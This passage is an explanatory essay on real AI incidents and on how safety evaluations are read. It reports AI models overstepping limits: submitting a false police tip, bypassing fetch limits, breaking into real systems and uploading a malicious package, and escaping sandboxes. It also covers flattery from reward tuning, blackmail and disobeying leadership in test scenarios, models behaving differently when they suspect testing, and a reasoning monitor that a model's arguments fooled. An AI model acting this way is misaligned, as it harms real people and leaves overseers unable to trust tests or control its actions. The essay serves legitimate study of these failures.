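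These counts can't be used to rank the dangers. Many of the robots had no AI, since conventional programs control most industrial robots and surgeons control surgical ones remotely. Most of the car crashes involved Teslas, but it is often unclear whether Autopilot was on, and the number of crashes also depends on how many Teslas are on the road. Most of the generative AI cases classed as hazardous guidance involved advice that could have killed someone but caused no reported harm. Tuovinen sorted the cases alone and describes the findings as tentative.

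The databases probably miss some kinds of incident more than others. A car crash leaves a wreck and a police report, but a death after months of conversation with a chatbot enters a database only if someone reads the conversation and suspects a connection. Even then, a handful of cases can't establish that the chatbot caused the death. Tuovinen is particularly concerned about systems that influence people psychologically, because their risks may be less well understood than those of systems that make life-or-death decisions directly. In the assassination attempt and both suicides, the person had reportedly become emotionally attached to the chatbot.

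### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A chatbot can encourage people's harmful ideas because its training rewarded agreement. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The updated model praised bad plans and endorsed users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the adjustments had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

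Invented figures show how this can happen without a fault in the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If training adds the ratings with weight w, the totals are

honest: 1.0 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.8 + 0.9w

Training favours the honest answer when w is below 0.5 and the flattering answer when w is above 0.5, even though each answer's scores on the two signals stay the same.

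OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated evaluations looked good, a small trial suggested that users liked the new model, and none of the release checks tested specifically for flattery. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on both.

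This is mainly a failure of the training signal, which Hubinger would class as an outer alignment failure. Making the model more robust would only have made it flatter people more reliably. But the ratings accurately measured something users wanted at the time. They were a poor training signal only if the intended objective was to serve those users over a longer period, which OpenAI says it was. OpenAI's diagnosis is less certain than an experimental result, because the company published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings.

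### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents can do more direct damage than chatbots because they act on other people's systems. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour that the company had found in Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
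- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in a Philadelphia police tip form. It wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description", but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the site gave no description of the killer. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached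 investigators. Police learned about it from Anthropic nearly 12 weeks later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised the company for the delay.

The model's instructions may have contributed to the tip. They banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not ban filling in forms in general. The model may have treated anything not on the list as allowed, which would make the tip a failure of specification that a longer list might have prevented. But a careful person with the same list would know not to lie to murder investigators, and "anything destructive" arguably covers false evidence. The model may instead have taken the exercise for a harmless mock-up, which would make the tip an honest error about its situation. Or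 training may have rewarded completed tasks so heavily that the model entered whatever would complete the form.

Anthropic describes most of the other cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The model that wrote the tip faced no such restriction. Whether persistence is a fault depends on what the restriction is for. A good programmer will find a way around a download limit that is a bug, but should stop and ask if the limit is there for security.

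Rerunning the task after telling the model that the limit is deliberate could help distinguish the explanations. If the model stops using link shorteners, it had probably misread the situation. If it understands the reason for the limit and still uses them, it is giving too much weight to finishing the task, which is closer to a wrong aim. Anthropic has published such reruns for a more serious set of incidents.

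### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were attempting *capture-the-flag* exercises, which involve retrieving a secret piece of data from a simulated network. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. They also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that released models have.

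The company examined three of the incidents in depth. It restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence available to them.

| Model | What it did | How it described its situation | Results of the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company was real but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often after seeing clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
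| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped on realising they were real | It had reached a complete replica of the internet | It usually kept attacking |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it | The environment was simulated | Clearer signs of reality made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |

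The three cases need different diagnoses. Opus 4.7 had made an unjustified assumption about what its task allowed, and correcting it usually improved the model's behaviour. This fits a misread instruction, though the model was also reckless in not checking. Most of the evidence the research model collected suggested that the internet was real, and it consistently interpreted that evidence in a way that favoured carrying on with the task. Its mistake about the internet therefore may not have been an honest error, though it first looks like one.

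Mythos 5 is the clearest case of behaviour that was not a mistake. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that nothing was real, but changing the evidence about whether this was true hardly changed its actions. Anthropic also showed the results of the model's commands, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that hadn't seen the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system, so the model had the skill to interpret them. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

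In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After the reruns, it attributed them to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints about the company appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), objected to a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked back the letter. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still emphasises the misconfiguration, on the grounds that the setup gave the model false information and the model treated it as true.

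The misconfiguration was necessary for the break-ins, as Anthropic accepts, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5's behaviour changed little as evidence grew that it was not in a simulation. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) further weakens misconfiguration as an explanation, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that exercise was probably between 11% and 35%.

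Calling this misalignment doesn't imply a hidden goal. Anthropic found no sign that the models wanted anything beyond solving the exercise, and none of them tried to hide what it had done. Moody objects to describing such agents as "rogue" because the word treats them as people and obscures other issues. Google DeepMind defines misalignment as knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, so whether Mythos 5 was misaligned in that sense depends on what it "knew". The behaviour of the separate copies suggests that it had the information. Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity provides only weak evidence for the same conclusion.

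Rates calculated from these incidents depend heavily on which situations are included. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It then found the fourth incident in transcripts it had overlooked. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. But in a simulated replica of the exercise that led to the PyPI upload, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30% of the time. The fault was common in that situation but rare in Anthropic's records because the company had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

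The incidents also exposed a weakness in one set of monitors, which read the models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Such a monitor is a helper in FAR.AI's sense, and a mistaken argument misled it even though, as far as anyone knows, no training had optimised the model against it. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now runs a classifier that stops an attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the limits on the 737 MAX's flight-control software, the classifier protects people whichever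 diagnosis is right.

### Sandbox tests of Claude Mythos 5.2

Tests before release give developers more control than incidents do, since they can give several models the same temptation. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a *sandbox*, a closed environment for running programs, that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside it:

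| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to dismiss as noise, and is encouraging because the more capable model misbehaved less. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate test by AISI, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

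Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, creates a distribution shift between testing and use. Even when a task has the same wording in both settings, tests often contain cues such as invented company names or a suspiciously convenient password. If a model's behaviour depends on these cues, its behaviour in tests is not a representative sample of its behaviour in use. Unlike a shift from clean recordings to noisy ones, this shift can grow as models become more capable, because they get better at detecting the cues.

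The effect on test results can be calculated. Let a be the rate of misbehaviour when the model takes its situation for a test, and b the rate when it takes it for real. Let r be the share of test scenarios that it recognises as tests, and q the share of comparable real situations that it mistakes for tests. Then

rate in tests = ra + (1 − r)b

rate in use = qa + (1 − q)b

rate in use − rate in tests = (r − q)(b − a)

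*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reports that, in one scenario, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 6.5% of runs in which it said it was in a test and 55.1% of runs in which it said the situation was real. If it recognised 90% of tests and mistook 10% of comparable real situations for tests (both figures are invented), its blackmail rate would be about 11% in tests and 50% in use. This calculation assumes that the model's belief caused the difference, but something else about those runs might have affected both the belief and the behaviour.

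A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. In Anthropic's replica of the PyPI exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they seem more likely to act harmfully when they believe a situation is simulated than when they believe it is real. Such a model is still dangerous if it mistakes real use for a simulation. In the original incidents, models described the real internet as a simulation, so the chance of that mistake was not close to zero.

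The 3.1% average is therefore compatible with a wide range of misbehaviour rates in scenarios the model didn't take for tests. Suppose Mythos 5.2 took 96% of the sandbox scenarios for tests. (AISI's figure comes from different scenarios, and considering that something might be a test is weaker than believing it.) If all the misbehaviour came from the other 4%, the rate there would be 3.1/4, or about 78%. If none of it did, the rate there would be zero. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing separate rates for runs in which the model did and didn't voice suspicion that it was being tested.

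Test awareness also shrinks the useful sample. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent scenarios, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such scenarios is below 0.3%. But if it believes 960 of them are tests, only 40 show how it behaves when it believes the stakes are real. Passing all 40 shows, with the same confidence, only that its failure rate in that condition is below about 7%. Giving the 40 more weight doesn't help, because they are too few to reveal a rare fault. Developers need tests that the model can't tell from real work, or careful monitoring of real work.

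Even a realistic scenario can be hard to interpret if people disagree about the right behaviour. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes one in which Claude raised a safety concern about a model Anthropic planned to launch. A simulated version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Claude to stop, but it continued and helped an employee blow the whistle. This behaviour was misaligned if the intended objective was obedience to the company's leadership, but may have been aligned if the objective was to prevent harm. The Bureau notes that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about what they prove, although the lead researcher maintained that the findings expose serious gaps in control and accountability.

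### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Companies combine tests, incidents and knowledge of their own training into an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent any remaining misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It lists as one limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

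METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that its conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

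Limited capabilities would keep even a badly misaligned model from causing a catastrophe, so METR's agreement is little evidence that the models are aligned. The next model could also be capable enough that this reason no longer holds. Strong evidence of alignment would have made greater capability less of a concern. The break-ins support METR's doubts, because Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe.

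Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Before the review appeared, Anthropic had signed a separate agreement that gives METR much wider access to investigate the break-ins, including by letting employees share confidential information.

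Evaluators with better access would still have to decide which methods to use. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that people can work out standards before auditors apply them.

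The amount of evidence made public varies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions the report identifies. Anthropic redacted much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers.

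That assessment concerned how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research, which affects how long limited capabilities will remain a source of safety. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
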